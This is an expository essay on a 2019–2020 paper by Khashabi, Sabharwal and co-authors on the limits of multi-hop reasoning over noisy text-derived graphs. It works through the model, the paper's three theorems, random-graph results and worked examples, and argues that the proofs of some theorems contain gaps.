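# Khashabi, Sabharwal and Co-authors on the Theoretical Limits of Multi-hop Reasoning in Language Understanding

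## The question the paper asked and its model of words and meanings

Multi-hop reasoning, a long-standing problem in natural language processing, means answering a question by chaining several facts, where each hop is one step from a fact or concept to a directly related one. In the late 2010s, question-answering programs improved when they combined two or three facts but got worse as they combined more. In January 2019, Khashabi, Sadeqi Azer and three colleagues offered a mathematical explanation in *On the Capabilities and Limitations of Reasoning for Natural Language Understanding*. They treated text as a faulty copy of a hidden network of meanings and asked when a program with access only to the copy can tell whether two meanings are connected. They proved three theorems. The first shows that a simple method works over a few hops if errors are rare enough. The second shows that this method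 fails with more errors and more hops, and the third extends the failure to any method.

### Semantic drift before 2019

Khashabi, Sabharwal and their co-authors took their puzzle from experiments. *Higher-order Lexical Semantic Models for Non-factoid Answer Reranking*, by Fried, Jansen and colleagues (2015), tested chaining word associations on 10,000 "how" questions from Yahoo! Answers, a website where users answered each other's questions and voted for the best reply. The program had to put the winning reply first. It had learned from about 68,000 other questions and answers which words in a question tend to go with which words in an answer, and these associations form a graph. If the program has learned that breakfast goes with pancakes and pancakes with hashbrowns, it can connect breakfast to hashbrowns and pick out a reply that praises a diner's hashbrowns.

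With direct associations only, this program ranked the winning reply first for 27.33% of the test questions. Adding chains of two associations raised the figure to 29.01%, and chains of three raised it to 30.49%, but with chains of four it fell to 29.65%. Fried and colleagues attributed the drop to semantic drift, the tendency of a chain of linked facts to lose its connection to the question as it grows. For example, "hashbrowns" leads to "potato" and "potato" leads to "field", so a question about breakfast can be matched with answers about wheat fields or soccer fields. On average, a word had 31 direct associates in a vocabulary of 103,797, but with chains of four it had 15,736, or about 15% of the vocabulary.

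However, the drop at four is less than one percentage point, and the significance tests compared each program only with its own direct version. Another program, which used word vectors learned from a much larger body of text, gained nothing from chains of any length. So the results are stronger evidence that the gains stop early than that longer chains do harm.

Stopping early matters if questions need long chains of facts, as elementary-school science questions seemed to. In 2018, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues wrote out explanations for 1,680 exam questions in *WorldTree*. They used an average of 6.3 facts per question, compared with an earlier estimate of four, while the systems they reviewed seemed to falter after two. The number of facts needed depends on how much the explanation spells out. Jansen and colleagues wrote theirs for someone who knows less than a five-year-old, so they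 included statements such as "a tree is a kind of living thing". A science teacher might need only one of the six facts.

Jansen (2018), in *Multi-hop Inference for Sentence-level TextGraphs*, examined how hard it is to find facts that belong together. He took 14 exam questions and linked sentences that had a noun, verb or adjective in common. He then made 9,784 judgments by hand of how likely a sentence was to help explain the right answer. For a question about the purpose of a peach tree's flowers (to attract bees), a sentence about the life span of a worker bee shares a word with the answer but does not help explain it.

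Jansen examined pairs of linked sentences in which one sentence shared a word with the question and the other shared a word with the answer. Both sentences were highly relevant in 3.0% of these pairs from two study guides for the exams. In Simple Wikipedia, which had 848,920 sentences, this was true of only 0.04% of pairs, so more text made the search harder. Jansen extrapolated to chains of four facts and estimated the chance of a good one at about 1 in 187,000 for the study guides and 1 in 17 million for Simple Wikipedia.

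These odds are for a program that follows shared words blindly. When Jansen kept only pairs of sentences that shared at least two further words with each other, the figure for study guides rose from 3.0% to 12.5%, so a more selective program can do much better than chance, but how much better was unknown. The programs of the time may have selected links poorly, or the text may no longer have held the information they needed, in which case a better program would not help.

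### The authors and the three versions

Daniel Khashabi worked on that question as a doctoral student of Dan Roth at the University of Pennsylvania, with Erfan Sadeqi Azer of Indiana University and Tushar Khot and Ashish Sabharwal of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Khashabi had run into the limit in his own work. In his thesis, *Reasoning-Driven Question-Answering for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), he recalled that a system he had built with Khot, Sabharwal and Roth worked well only for chains of one, two and sometimes three hops.

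The five authors posted their paper on 8 January 2019 and revised it on 11 September 2019 and 1 May 2020, the last time under a new title, *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections*. The main claim became narrower between the first version and the third. They first wrote that, past a certain number of hops, no system was likely to recover "any useful property" of the hidden network. In the third version they wrote only that no system was likely to correctly answer a query that needed that many hops. The narrower claim fits the mathematics better, since all three theorems are only about whether two meanings are connected.

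The paper also forms the eighth chapter of Khashabi's thesis, and Sabharwal sat on the thesis committee. In August 2019 it was still a preprint. Khashabi listed conference proceedings for the other five papers behind the thesis, but only an online address for this one.

### Two graphs and the noise between them

The paper's running example is the question of whether a metal spoon is a good conductor of heat. In its model, a meaning graph is a network of n concepts that contains every true relation and no false ones. The question is easy to answer in this graph because a path of two hops leads from metal spoon to metal to thermal conductor.

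Khashabi and colleagues place this graph in the human mind, where a program cannot access it. The program has only the linguistic graph, a network of words or short phrases built from text. It finds "present day spoons" in one place and "the metal spoons" in another, and has to work out that they are the same thing for this question. The link between metal and heat may come from a sentence such as "dense materials such as metals and stones are good conductors of heat", which also counts stones as good conductors, a claim that is doubtful at best. Khashabi and colleagues apply this model to neural networks as well as older rule-based programs, reasoning that both work from language.

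Khashabi, Sabharwal and their co-authors name four faults of language. It is redundant, since "CPU" and "computer processor" mean the same thing, and ambiguous, since "chips" has several meanings. It is also incomplete, because people rarely write down what everyone knows, and inaccurate, because some of what they write is wrong. A random procedure turns any meaning graph into a linguistic graph with all four faults.

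The procedure starts by giving each meaning several words. The number can vary, but the proofs assume it is the same, λ, for every meaning. For every two different meanings, the procedure then considers all λ² pairs of a word for one and a word for the other. It links each pair of words with probability p₊ if the meanings are related, and may still link them, with probability p₋, if they are not.

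So far, no two words for the same meaning are linked. The program tries to identify these synonyms with a similarity judgement, which misses a true pair with probability ε₊ and mistakes two words with different meanings for synonyms with probability ε₋. The program counts two words as directly connected if a fact links them or if it judges them similar.

| Parameter | What it sets | Fault of language |
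|---|---|---|
| Copies per meaning, λ | How many words stand for each meaning | Redundancy |
| Survival rate, p₊ | Chance that a true relation appears as a link between a given pair of matching words | Incompleteness |
| Wrong-fact rate, p₋ | Chance that a wrong fact links two words with unrelated meanings | Inaccuracy |
| Wrong-similarity rate, ε₋ | Chance of taking two words with different meanings for synonyms | Ambiguity |
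| Missed-synonym rate, ε₊ | Chance of failing to recognise two words with the same meaning | Redundancy that the program fails to see through |

The paper models ambiguity indirectly, as the risk that the program confuses two separate words in the linguistic graph, such as "bat" the animal and "bat" the sports equipment.

A program following links cannot distinguish a wrong fact from a wrong judgement of similarity, so the theorems combine the two error rates into one false-link rate, q = p₋ + ε₋ − p₋ε₋. The last term avoids double-counting pairs that have both errors. The neighbourhood size B(d) is the largest number of meanings within d hops of any one meaning in the meaning graph, including that meaning. To exclude trivial cases, the theorems assume that every kind of error sometimes occurs, that wrong facts are much rarer than surviving true ones, and that no neighbourhood covers a large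 part of the graph.

A tiny case shows the procedure at work. Take three meanings, *metal spoon*, *metal* and *heat conductor*, with *metal* related to the other two. Give each meaning two words:

- *metal spoon*: "present-day spoons" and "metal spoons"
- *metal*: "metals" and "metallic materials"
- *heat conductor*: "good conductors of heat" and "thermal conductors"

Suppose p₊ = 0.5, ε₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = ε₋ = 0.05, so q = 0.0975. Six words form fifteen pairs. Eight pairs join words with related meanings, and each is connected with probability 0.525, a little above p₊ because a mistaken judgement of similarity can also connect them. Four pairs join a spoon word to a conductor word, and each has a false link with probability 0.0975. The other three are pairs of synonyms, and the program recognises each with probability 0.8.

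Suppose that in one run only two fact links appear, one between "metal spoons" and "metals" and one between "metallic materials" and "thermal conductors", and that the program recognises all three pairs of synonyms and makes no false connections. It can then get from "present-day spoons" to "good conductors of heat" through "metal spoons", "metals", "metallic materials" and "thermal conductors". This path takes five steps between words to cover two hops between meanings. If the program had missed that "metals" and "metallic materials" mean the same thing, the path would have stopped at "metals", even though the facts about spoons were unchanged.

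### Telling connected from unconnected

Khashabi, Sabharwal and their co-authors study the d-connectivity problem. Given the linguistic graph and two of its words, a program must decide whether a path of d hops connects their meanings or no path does. The problem excludes cases in between, such as a path much longer than d. The natural method is the path test, which answers "connected" if a short enough path joins the two words and "not connected" otherwise.

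Links appear at random, so the path test will sometimes be wrong. To measure how good the test is, the paper starts with the evidence it uses. An observation γ-separates the two cases if its probability is at least γ higher when the meanings are connected than when they are not. The value of γ ranges from 0 for no evidence to 1 for perfect evidence.

In the spoon example, the observation is that some path joins "present-day spoons" to "good conductors of heat". A path of any length counts, because with six words no path needs more than five steps. Across all possible linguistic graphs, weighted by probability, such a path exists 87% of the time. Removing the relation between *metal* and *heat conductor* from the meaning graph disconnects spoons from heat conductors, but a path between the two words still exists 48% of the time, because a false link could bridge the gap in eight places. The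 separation is the difference, about 0.39.

What one wants in the end is right answers. A program is γ-accurate if it gives the right answer with probability at least γ in each of the two cases. Khashabi and colleagues show in two lines that separation guarantees accuracy. Write P₁ for probabilities when the meanings are connected and P₂ for probabilities when they are not, and let the program answer "connected" exactly when it makes the observation. Then:

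P₁("connected") − P₂("connected") ≥ γ

P₁("connected") + P₂("not connected") ≥ 1 + γ

The second line follows from the first because P₂("connected") is 1 − P₂("not connected"). Neither probability on the left of the second line can be more than 1, so each must be at least γ. These are the chances of a right answer in the two cases, so both are high enough, as accuracy requires. The program answers from the one graph it has, without having to compute any of these probabilities.

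The guarantee is loose. In the spoon example, the path test is right 87% of the time when the meanings are connected and 52% of the time when they are not, so it is 0.52-accurate with a separation of only 0.39. The converse is false, since a program that ignores the graph and tosses a coin is 0.5-accurate but has zero separation. A guarantee of γ-accuracy is therefore useful only when γ is above one half.

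### What the model leaves out

Links in both graphs have no labels and no direction. "Made of", "has the property" and "is the opposite of" all count as the same kind of link, so a path shows only that two concepts are somehow related. Answering a real question usually requires knowing how they are related. A spoon is made of metal and metal conducts heat, so we can conclude that the spoon conducts heat, but many other two-hop paths don't support any conclusion. Khashabi listed direction and conditional reasoning among the model's omissions, and wrote that some of its assumptions "may or may not stand the test of time".

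Context plays only a small part in the model. A word in the linguistic graph can stand for a word as used in a particular sentence, and a program that reads context well would presumably have lower error rates. But the rates are the same for every pair of words and do not depend on the question being asked, whereas a person reading a question about breakfast does not think about soccer fields.

Errors in the model are also independent of one another, whereas errors in real text cluster. In one example of drift in *WorldTree*, a program brings in a sentence about Apple computers while working out whether apples are a kind of fruit. A program that makes this mistake once will probably make it in every sentence about the company, but it is unlikely to confuse apples with thermal conductors. In the model, every pair of words with different meanings is equally likely to be wrongly judged similar.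 This spreads false links evenly over the whole graph, which makes them very effective at creating short cuts between distant places.

Khashabi, Sabharwal and their co-authors knew that plain connectivity was a simplification and gave reasons for starting there. It is common to many tasks that involve chains of facts, and it keeps the analysis clear. It also contrasts two extreme cases, a definite path and no path at all, and a program that cannot tell these apart seems to have little hope of making finer distinctions. They expected similar impossibility results for other kinds of reasoning that rely on connectivity.

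That expectation is reasonable but not guaranteed, because labels add information as well as complexity. A program that requires a "made of" link followed by a "has the property" link can rule out most false paths at once, whereas the path test cannot use labels to tell good paths from bad ones.

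## When following links between words works and when it fails

The accuracy of the path test depends on its cut-off, the length of the longest path it accepts. If the cut-off is too low, the test misses true paths that are long, and if it is too high, false links have more chances to complete a path.

Khashabi and colleagues set the cut-off at λd + λ − 1 links, where λ is the number of words per meaning and d is the number of hops. This is the most links a true chain can need if the words for each meaning are connected. The chain visits d + 1 meanings. The path between words needs one link for each hop, and at each meaning it may need up to λ − 1 more to move between synonyms until it reaches the word that has the next fact. The total is d + (d + 1)(λ − 1), which simplifies to λd + λ − 1. In the spoon example, with two words per meaning and two hops, the cut-off is five links, the length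 of the path from "present-day spoons" to "good conductors of heat".

### The guarantee for a few hops

Theorem 1 applies when false links are rare enough to satisfy

q · B(d)² < 1 / (2eλ²n)

where e is about 2.718. The theorem then guarantees that the path test is γ*-accurate, with

γ* = (1 − (1 − p₊)^(λ²))^d × (1 − 2e³ε₊^(λ/2))^(d+1) − 2en(λB(d))²q

This form sets ε₋ to zero and counts wrong judgements of similarity in p₊ and p₋ instead.

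The part before the minus sign is a lower bound on the chance that the test finds the true path when the meanings are connected. A hop disappears from the linguistic graph only if all λ² pairs of matching words fail to be linked, which has probability (1 − p₊)^(λ²), so the first bracket gives the chance that every hop keeps at least one link. With one word per meaning and p₊ = 0.9, all ten hops of a ten-hop path survive only 35% of the time. With three words per meaning and the same p₊, a hop is lost only if all nine pairs fail, which has a probability of one in a billion.

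The bracketed term containing ε₊ accounts for the synonyms. The proof requires every group of synonyms along the path to be connected. Khashabi and colleagues got the bound by simplifying Edgar Gilbert's 1959 formula for the probability that a random graph is connected.

The subtracted term accounts for unconnected meanings, where any path must be false. The proof sorts the words into blocks of at most λB(d) words, the size of the largest neighbourhood. Two blocks have at most (λB(d))² pairs of words between them, so the chance of a false link is at most (λB(d))²q. Adding up the chances for all chains of blocks within the cut-off gives the subtracted term. The theorem's condition on q requires this term to be less than 1.

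For example, suppose there are a million concepts with three words each, and no concept has more than 50 concepts within three hops. The parameters are p₊ = 0.9, ε₊ = 0.01 and q = 10⁻¹². For a question that needs three hops, the chance that every hop survives is practically 1, the bound for the synonyms is 0.85 and the subtracted term is 0.12, so γ* is about 0.73. Three million words form about 4.5 trillion pairs, so this value of q means only four or five false links in the whole graph. The theorem's condition would allow about 37.

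At ten hops, the part before the minus sign falls to about 0.64, even with no false links. Almost all of this drop comes from the simplification of Gilbert's formula rather than from semantic drift. Three synonyms stay connected if the program recognises at least two of the three pairs, which happens 99.97% of the time when ε₊ is 0.01. The simplified formula guarantees only 96%. With the exact figure, the result at ten hops is 0.997, so in this example the true path hardly weakens as it gets longer, and the danger in long chains comes from false links.

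### A flaw in the proof of Theorem 1

The proof undercounts those false links because it assumes that only false links join one block to another, when true relations also join neighbouring blocks. The cut-off allows λd + λ − 1 links, and each of them can be a true hop, so the test can reach words well beyond d hops from its starting word. A false link at that distance can complete a path, but the formula does not count it.

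An example that is not in the paper shows that the guarantee can fail. It has two separate trees of concepts. In each tree, the top concept has ten concepts below it, each of those has ten more, and so on for four levels below the top, which makes 11,111 concepts per tree. Every concept has five words, p₊ and ε₊ stay at 0.9 and 0.01, and q is 10⁻⁹. The task is to decide whether a single hop connects the two top concepts. No concept has more than 12 concepts within one hop, counting itself, so the condition holds and the theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.56.

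However, about three billion pairs of words have one word in each tree, so there are on average about three false links between the trees, and at least one 95% of the time. The cut-off for one hop is nine links, which is enough to go down four levels of one tree, across a false link and up four levels of the other. The path test therefore gives the right answer only about 5% of the time.

The theorem becomes correct if B(d) is replaced with B(λd + λ − 1), the size of the neighbourhood that the test can really reach. Any false path consists of stretches of true links separated by false links, and each stretch stays inside such a neighbourhood. The repaired condition is much stricter, since neighbourhoods usually grow fast with distance.

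The example with a million concepts still holds. A direct count of the false links that could complete a path of 11 links puts the chance of a false path below one in a thousand, far less than the formula's 0.12. The formula overstates how far the test can travel, but multiplying by n also makes it greatly overstate the chance of a false path, and here the second error is much larger. The test is right more than 99% of the time in both cases. So the path test works over a few hops when false links are very rare, but γ* is a poor measure of how well it works.

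### The small-world effect

Theorem 2 covers more noise and longer chains. It states that if q is at least c/(λn) for some constant c above 1, and d is at least of order log n, the path test will almost surely classify every pair as connected. The test would then always be wrong about unconnected meanings, so it would not be γ-accurate for any γ above zero.

There are λn words, so a false-link rate of 1/(λn) means one false link per word on average. In the example with a million concepts, that is about 1.5 million false links, some 40,000 times the 37 that Theorem 1 allowed. This is still a modest amount of error by ordinary standards. If a concept has four relations, each of its words has about 11 true links, so more than nine links in ten would be correct.

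The theorem depends on the small-world effect, named after the idea that a short chain of acquaintances joins any two strangers. Chung (2008), in *A whirlwind tour of random graphs*, traces it to experiments by the psychologist Stanley Milgram in 1967, which suggested chains of at most six. Distances are short because the number of people within reach multiplies at every step. If each word has two false links on average, about two words are one step away, four are two steps away and eight are three steps away. After 21 or 22 steps, the number reaches all three million words in the example.

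Chung and Lu proved in *The average distances in random graphs with given expected degrees* that the average distance in a large random graph is close to this estimate, log N / log c for N nodes with c links each. With three words per concept, the path test allows 24 links or more once a question needs eight hops. By then, false links alone can usually connect the two words.

The value of c matters more than you would expect from the theorem's wording. With 1.1 false links per word instead of two, the same estimate gives about 156 steps, and the path test allows that many links only when a question needs about 52 hops or more. The condition that d is "of order log n" therefore has to mean that d is a large enough multiple of log n, and this multiple grows without limit as c approaches 1.

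### Every pair or most pairs

In Theorem 2, Khashabi and colleagues use Chung and Lu's result to conclude that a short path joins any two words. The result does not quite establish this, because Chung and Lu measure distances only between nodes that are already connected by some path. A random graph with an average of one or two links per node usually leaves many nodes disconnected from the rest. Chung explains that once the average passes one link per node, a single giant component appears that contains a fixed share of the nodes, while the others remain in tiny groups.

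| False links per word | Share of words in the giant component | Share of pairs with both words in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% |

These figures come from applying the standard giant-component formula to false links alone. For false links alone to connect every word, their rate must be higher by a factor of about log(λn), which comes to 15 false links per word in the example. Khashabi and colleagues quote this requirement in their proof of Theorem 3 but do not apply it to Theorem 2.

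Recognising synonyms connects many more concepts. If the program treats the three words for each concept as synonyms, one false link per word gives each concept three false links, and 94% of concepts end up in the giant component. True relations add more. So "every pair" in Theorem 2 should read "most pairs" in a case like this, or the theorem should assume a higher rate of false links. The practical result is much the same, since a test that wrongly connects 88% of unconnected pairs is useless. But the claim that the test fails for every γ above zero requires the higher rate.

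### Between the two theorems

In the example, neither theorem covers the range between 37 and 1.5 million false links. Work on random graphs suggests that the path test can fail over much of this range, depending on the shape of the meaning graph.

Krivelevich, Reichman and Samotij (2013), in *Smoothed analysis on connected graphs*, studied what happens when random links are added to a connected graph. They cite an earlier result by Béla Bollobás and Chung about a ring, where each node is joined only to its two neighbours. In a ring of a million nodes, the farthest nodes are half a million steps apart, but giving each node one extra link to a random partner cuts this to about 20. Krivelevich and colleagues proved that far fewer links are enough. For any connected graph of n nodes, adding each possible link with probability ε/n reduces all distances to order log n, however small the constant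 ε is.

This lowers the threshold in Theorem 2 for many meaning graphs. The theorem's proof ignores true links, so false links must form a network by themselves, which takes more than one false link per word. If true relations already tie the concepts into a few large networks, and enough of those relations survive in the text to hold each network together, false links only need to add shortcuts and bridges. One false link per hundred words would then be enough to make the path test fail, given enough hops.

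Even the four or five false links of the first example can be too many. Suppose that the million concepts form two unconnected halves, and that within each half any concept is at most 15 hops from any other. With q still at 10⁻¹², there are on average 2.25 false links between the halves, and there is at least one about 89% of the time. When there is one, the path test would wrongly connect any two concepts in different halves, because the cut-off for a ten-hop question is 32 links, enough to cross one half, the false link and the other half. If the concepts formed many small clusters instead, a few false links would join only a few of them, and the test would remain reliable.

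Whether the test works therefore depends on both the false-link rate and the number of words it can reach from each end, because a false link between any word in one set and any word in the other could complete a path. Longer chains need a higher cut-off, which enlarges both sets.

### The film experiment

Khashabi and colleagues also examined the evidence used by the path test in a real network of facts. They took the film relations from FB15k-237, a collection of facts drawn from the database Freebase, and used the resulting 2,855 entities and 4,682 relations as the meaning graph. From this they generated linguistic graphs with three words per entity, varying the wrong-fact rate p₋ and setting ε₋ to zero. For these 8,565 words, the threshold in Theorem 2 is about 0.0001, or one false link per word.

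They presented the results as a heat map. Each row is a wrong-fact rate, each column is a true distance between entities in the meaning graph, and the colour gives the average distance between the matching words. The last column is for entities with no connection. The path test can work for a given true distance only if the colour there differs from the colour in the last column.

At low noise, the colours differ clearly for entities a few hops apart, but less so as the true distance grows. At high noise, very short paths join almost all pairs of words, and the columns look alike. In the noisiest setting shown in the appendix, words were on average less than two links apart, whatever the true distance. Khashabi and colleagues report that the change comes around the predicted threshold. At that threshold, the graph has about 4,300 false links. If p₊ is above 0.5, as the model requires, the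 film relations would supply more than 21,000 true links, so the test fails even though most links are still correct.

The experiment used real facts, but Khashabi and colleagues generated the errors with the same random procedure that the theorems assume. They did not measure how often text about films contains wrong facts or how those errors cluster. The experiment therefore checks that the predicted effect appears in a graph of a few thousand entities, which matters because the theorems are about very large n, but it cannot show that real text behaves like the model. The heat map shows average distances rather than the test's error rate, and two groups of pairs can overlap considerably even when their averages differ.

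The caption gives a missed-synonym rate, ε₊, of 0.7, which is above the model's own limit of 0.5. Theorem 1 also doesn't apply at that rate. With three words per meaning, the theorem's bracket for synonyms is positive only when ε₊ is below about 0.085, and at 0.7 it is about −22.5, which cannot be a bound on a probability. The 0.7 may have been intended as the survival rate, p₊, which the model allows. If ε₊ is in fact 0.7, the program would miss most synonyms, and three words for the same entity would stay connected only about 22% of the time.

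## The claim that no algorithm can do better

A program cleverer than the path test could count the separate paths between two words, compare how many links each word has, or sort the words into clusters. Khashabi, Sabharwal and their co-authors meant their third theorem to cover all such programs. It applies when

q > c · log n / (λn) and d > log n

where c is any constant above 0 and log is the natural logarithm. For large enough n, the theorem states, no algorithm can tell with high probability whether a path of d hops joins two meanings or no path does. With a million concepts, three words each and c = 1, the threshold for q is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, or 14 false links per word, and the theorem covers questions that need at least 14 hops.

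The proof has a gap that cannot be closed, because a fairly simple program can do what the theorem rules out. If the theorem were right, text this noisy would not contain the information that long chains need, and better programs would not help.

### How the proof works

The proof starts with a meaning graph in which a path of d hops joins two meanings. It then removes the smallest set of relations that separates them. In a single chain, removing one relation is enough. The set is never larger than the number of relations either meaning has, since removing all of a meaning's relations would isolate it.

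Khashabi and colleagues generate a linguistic graph from each of these two meaning graphs, using the same random draws for both except for the word pairs that the removed relations affect. The two linguistic graphs therefore differ in only a few links, and the proof must show that no program can use this difference.

To compare the graphs, they write each one as a Laplacian matrix, a square table with a row and a column for every word. The diagonal entry for a word is its number of links. The entry for two different words is −1 if they are linked and 0 if not. For three words in a row, with the middle one linked to the other two, the Laplacian is

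| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Word 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Word 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, which is 3 for this one. Khashabi and colleagues divide each Laplacian by its norm and call the result normalised. They then argue that the norm of the difference between the two normalised matrices is at most

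√(2λ) · B(1) / √(n · log(λn))

With a million concepts, each with three words and four relations, this is about 0.003, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows.

In the last step, Khashabi and colleagues treat a program as a function that takes a normalised Laplacian and returns 1 for "connected" or 0 for "not connected". They rewrite this as a smooth function followed by a threshold. A smooth function changes little between nearby inputs, so they conclude that for large n both matrices almost always fall on the same side of the threshold. Every program would then give the same answer whether or not the meanings were connected.

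### Where the proof fails

As worded, the theorem rules out any algorithm that is γ-accurate for any γ above 0, but a coin toss is ½-accurate. The sensible reading is that no algorithm γ-separates the two cases, so none can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The proof fits this reading, since an algorithm that almost always gives both graphs the same answer barely separates them.

The bound of 0.003 is also wrong, because it uses a norm that is far too large. Khashabi and colleagues put the norm for a random graph of N nodes close to √(2N log N). For three million words, that is √(2 × 3,000,000 × 14.9), or about 9,500. But the norm of a Laplacian is never more than twice the largest number of links at any node. In this example, a word has on average about 14 false links, 11 true ones and two links to synonyms. The best-connected word has around 50 links, so the norm is at most about 100.

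Ding and Jiang (2010) proved the formula in *Spectral distributions of adjacency and Laplacian matrices of random graphs* for matrices whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1. They noted that their conditions fit an ordinary random graph only if the probability of a link stays away from 0 and 1 as the graph grows. In Theorem 3, that probability can shrink towards 0.

With the right norm, cutting one relation changes the normalised matrix by roughly 0.06 to 0.12, about 20 to 40 times the paper's bound. This error alone would not invalidate the theorem. The number of false links per word grows with log n at the theorem's threshold, so the distance still shrinks to zero, but much more slowly.

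The argument fails when it infers that no algorithm can distinguish two graphs because their Laplacians are close. Suppose two words each have 1,000 links to words of their own, and we add one link between the two. The normalised Laplacians with and without that link differ by less than half a percent. Yet a program that starts at one word and follows links will reach the other only if the added link is there. Using a smooth function does not prevent this, since its values for the two graphs can be very close and still lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

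Khashabi and colleagues refer here to functions with limited precision. Their argument might apply to a device that saw the whole matrix slightly blurred, but a program reads links one at a time, and each link is either present or absent.

A valid proof would have to compare probabilities instead of matrices. The usual measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two random procedures give to the same event. In the paper's terms, it is the best separation any observation can achieve. Addario-Berry, Angel and colleagues (2026) write in *The statistical threshold for planted matchings and spanning trees* that the probabilities of the two kinds of error in the best possible test add up to 1 minus this distance.

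Generating both graphs from shared random draws can show that the distance is small only if the two graphs usually come out identical, and here they almost never do. With p₊ = 0.9 and three words per meaning, removing a relation affects nine pairs of words, and all nine come out the same in both graphs only about once in a billion times.

Khashabi and colleagues also remark that a program is not given the location of the cut. This makes the task harder, and a correct proof for some cases could build on it. But a program that can tell true relations from false ones throughout the graph does not need the location. The paper's last revision keeps the theorem, and there seems to be no published criticism or correction of it.

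### Recovering a chain of 14 hops

Consider the same million concepts with three words each, p₊ = 0.9, ε₊ = 0.01, q = 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ and a negligible ε₋. If each concept has four relations, more than half of the links between words for different concepts are false. The path test is useless here, but the following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that another program succeeds.

The program uses redundancy to filter out false links. On average, about eight of the nine word pairs for a true relation are linked, while false links fall on word pairs at random and hardly ever connect the same two concepts three times. So the program groups synonyms, accepts a relation between two groups only if at least three of the nine word pairs are linked, and then looks for a path of accepted relations.

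There are 84 ways to choose three pairs out of nine, so the chance of accepting a false relation between two given concepts is about

84 × (4.6 × 10⁻⁶)³ ≈ 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁵

A million concepts form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so the expected number of false relations in the whole graph is 0.004. More than 99% of the time there are none, and in those cases the program never connects unconnected meanings.

It misses a true relation only if no more than two of the nine pairs are linked. The probabilities of zero, one and two links are

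10⁻⁹ + 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ + 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶

or about three in a million. A path of 14 hops also passes through 15 groups of synonyms, and each group holds together 99.97% of the time. All of them do so 99.5% of the time, and the missed relations barely change this figure. The program is therefore right more than 99% of the time in both cases.

The calculation needs a program that can distinguish links between facts from judgements of similarity. Khashabi and colleagues give algorithms access to both, but describe the algorithms as checking only whether two words are connected in either way. Even a program that had only the combined links could exploit redundancy. Both ends of a true link have synonyms, and the two ends share at least three neighbours 94% of the time. The expected number of false links between unconnected parts of the graph whose ends share that many neighbours is about 0.00002.

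The theorem allows ε₋ to be close to zero, since it restricts only the combined rate q. But it does matter that errors in the model are independent. If writers copied the same wrong fact from each other in different words, that fact could easily pass the three-link rule.

The theorem could still be formally true, because it applies only to n above some unspecified n₀ and a long enough chain will eventually break, but n₀ would have to be absurdly large. A program that can also pass through one piece of a split group fails at about 3.5 hops in a million, so it would recover a chain of 100,000 hops about 70% of the time. For log n to reach 100,000, n would have to be e^100,000, while the observable universe has only about e^184 atoms.

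For some meaning graphs, no value of n₀ makes the claim true. Suppose the concepts form large square grids, with each concept related to its four neighbours, and the question is whether two distant concepts lie in the same grid. A few missed relations are harmless because a search can go round them. The expected number of false relations falls as n grows, roughly in proportion to (log n)³/n. The program therefore stays more than 99% accurate however large n becomes.

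### One word per meaning

With one word per meaning, a relation has a single chance to appear in the text, and a true link looks just like a false one. In a graph of a million such words with 14 false links each, the expected number of false chains between two given words rises steeply with length, from about 0.04 for chains of four links to seven for chains of six and nine billion for chains of 14. A true chain of four links would stand out, but one of 14 would be indistinguishable from the false ones even if all its links appeared in the text, which happens only 23% of the time when p₊ = 0.9.

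A barrier is plausible here, and mathematicians have proved similar ones. In *Planting trees in graphs, and finding them back*, Massoulié, Stephan and Towsley (2018) studied a path hidden at random in a random graph, as a model of attackers communicating amid normal traffic. They asked when a test can detect the path, with the chances of a false alarm and of a miss both becoming negligible as the graph grows, and when a program can find the path's nodes. In the table, n is the number of nodes in the graph and μ is the average number of random links per node.

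| Random links per node | Nodes in the hidden path | Detecting it | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ below 1 | Somewhat below log n / log(1/μ) | Impossible | Impossible |
| μ below 1 | Above log n / log(1/μ), but far below n / log n | Easy | Easy |
| μ above 1 | Far below √n | Impossible | Impossible |
| μ above 1 | Far above √n, but far below n | Easy | Impossible |

In a graph of a million nodes with half a random link per node, the change comes at about 20 nodes, because random paths that long rarely occur. With more than one random link per node, long random paths are common. The hidden path is then detectable only through the links it adds to the total, and it must be much longer than √n, here 1,000 nodes, for that addition to exceed the total's normal fluctuation. At that length, a test can detect that the path exists even though no program can locate it.

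The threshold of one random link per node also appears in Theorem 2, where it marks the start of the small-world effect. But Massoulié and colleagues do not give the endpoints of the path, while the d-connectivity problem concerns two given words. A longer path is easier to detect when it could be anywhere, but between two given words a shorter path is easier to detect.

Their method can be adapted to named endpoints. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a given graph with a hidden path divided by its probability without one. If this ratio is nearly always close to 1 in graphs without a hidden path, the total variation distance is small and no test can reliably detect the path.

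Consider the simplest case, in which the meaning graph contains either a single chain of 14 hops between the two named concepts or no relations at all. With a million concepts and one word each, write r for p₊² divided by the number of false links per word, which is 0.81/13.8 or about 0.059. The average square of the likelihood ratio is then about 1/(1 − r)², or 1.13, and the separation is at most half the square root of the excess over 1:

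½ × √0.13 ≈ 0.18

Therefore, no program can be more than about 0.59-accurate. Most of this small advantage comes from the extra link the chain gives each of the two words. At the theorem's threshold, r shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the advantage disappears for any chain longer than log n and much shorter than √n. So in this special case the conclusion of Theorem 3 is correct if we read "γ-accurate" as "γ-separated", but it needs a different proof.

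### Other hidden structures

How much noise a program can handle when recovering a hidden structure depends on the information it is given in advance. Gaudio, Sandon and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Planted Cycles in a Random Graph*, hid cycles that pass through a fixed share of the graph's nodes. When the cycles cover a tenth of the nodes, a program can recover almost all of the hidden links as long as there are fewer than about 0.51 random links per node. If it is also given the list of nodes on the cycles, the limit rises to five. In the d-connectivity problem, a program is given only two nodes of the chain it is looking for.

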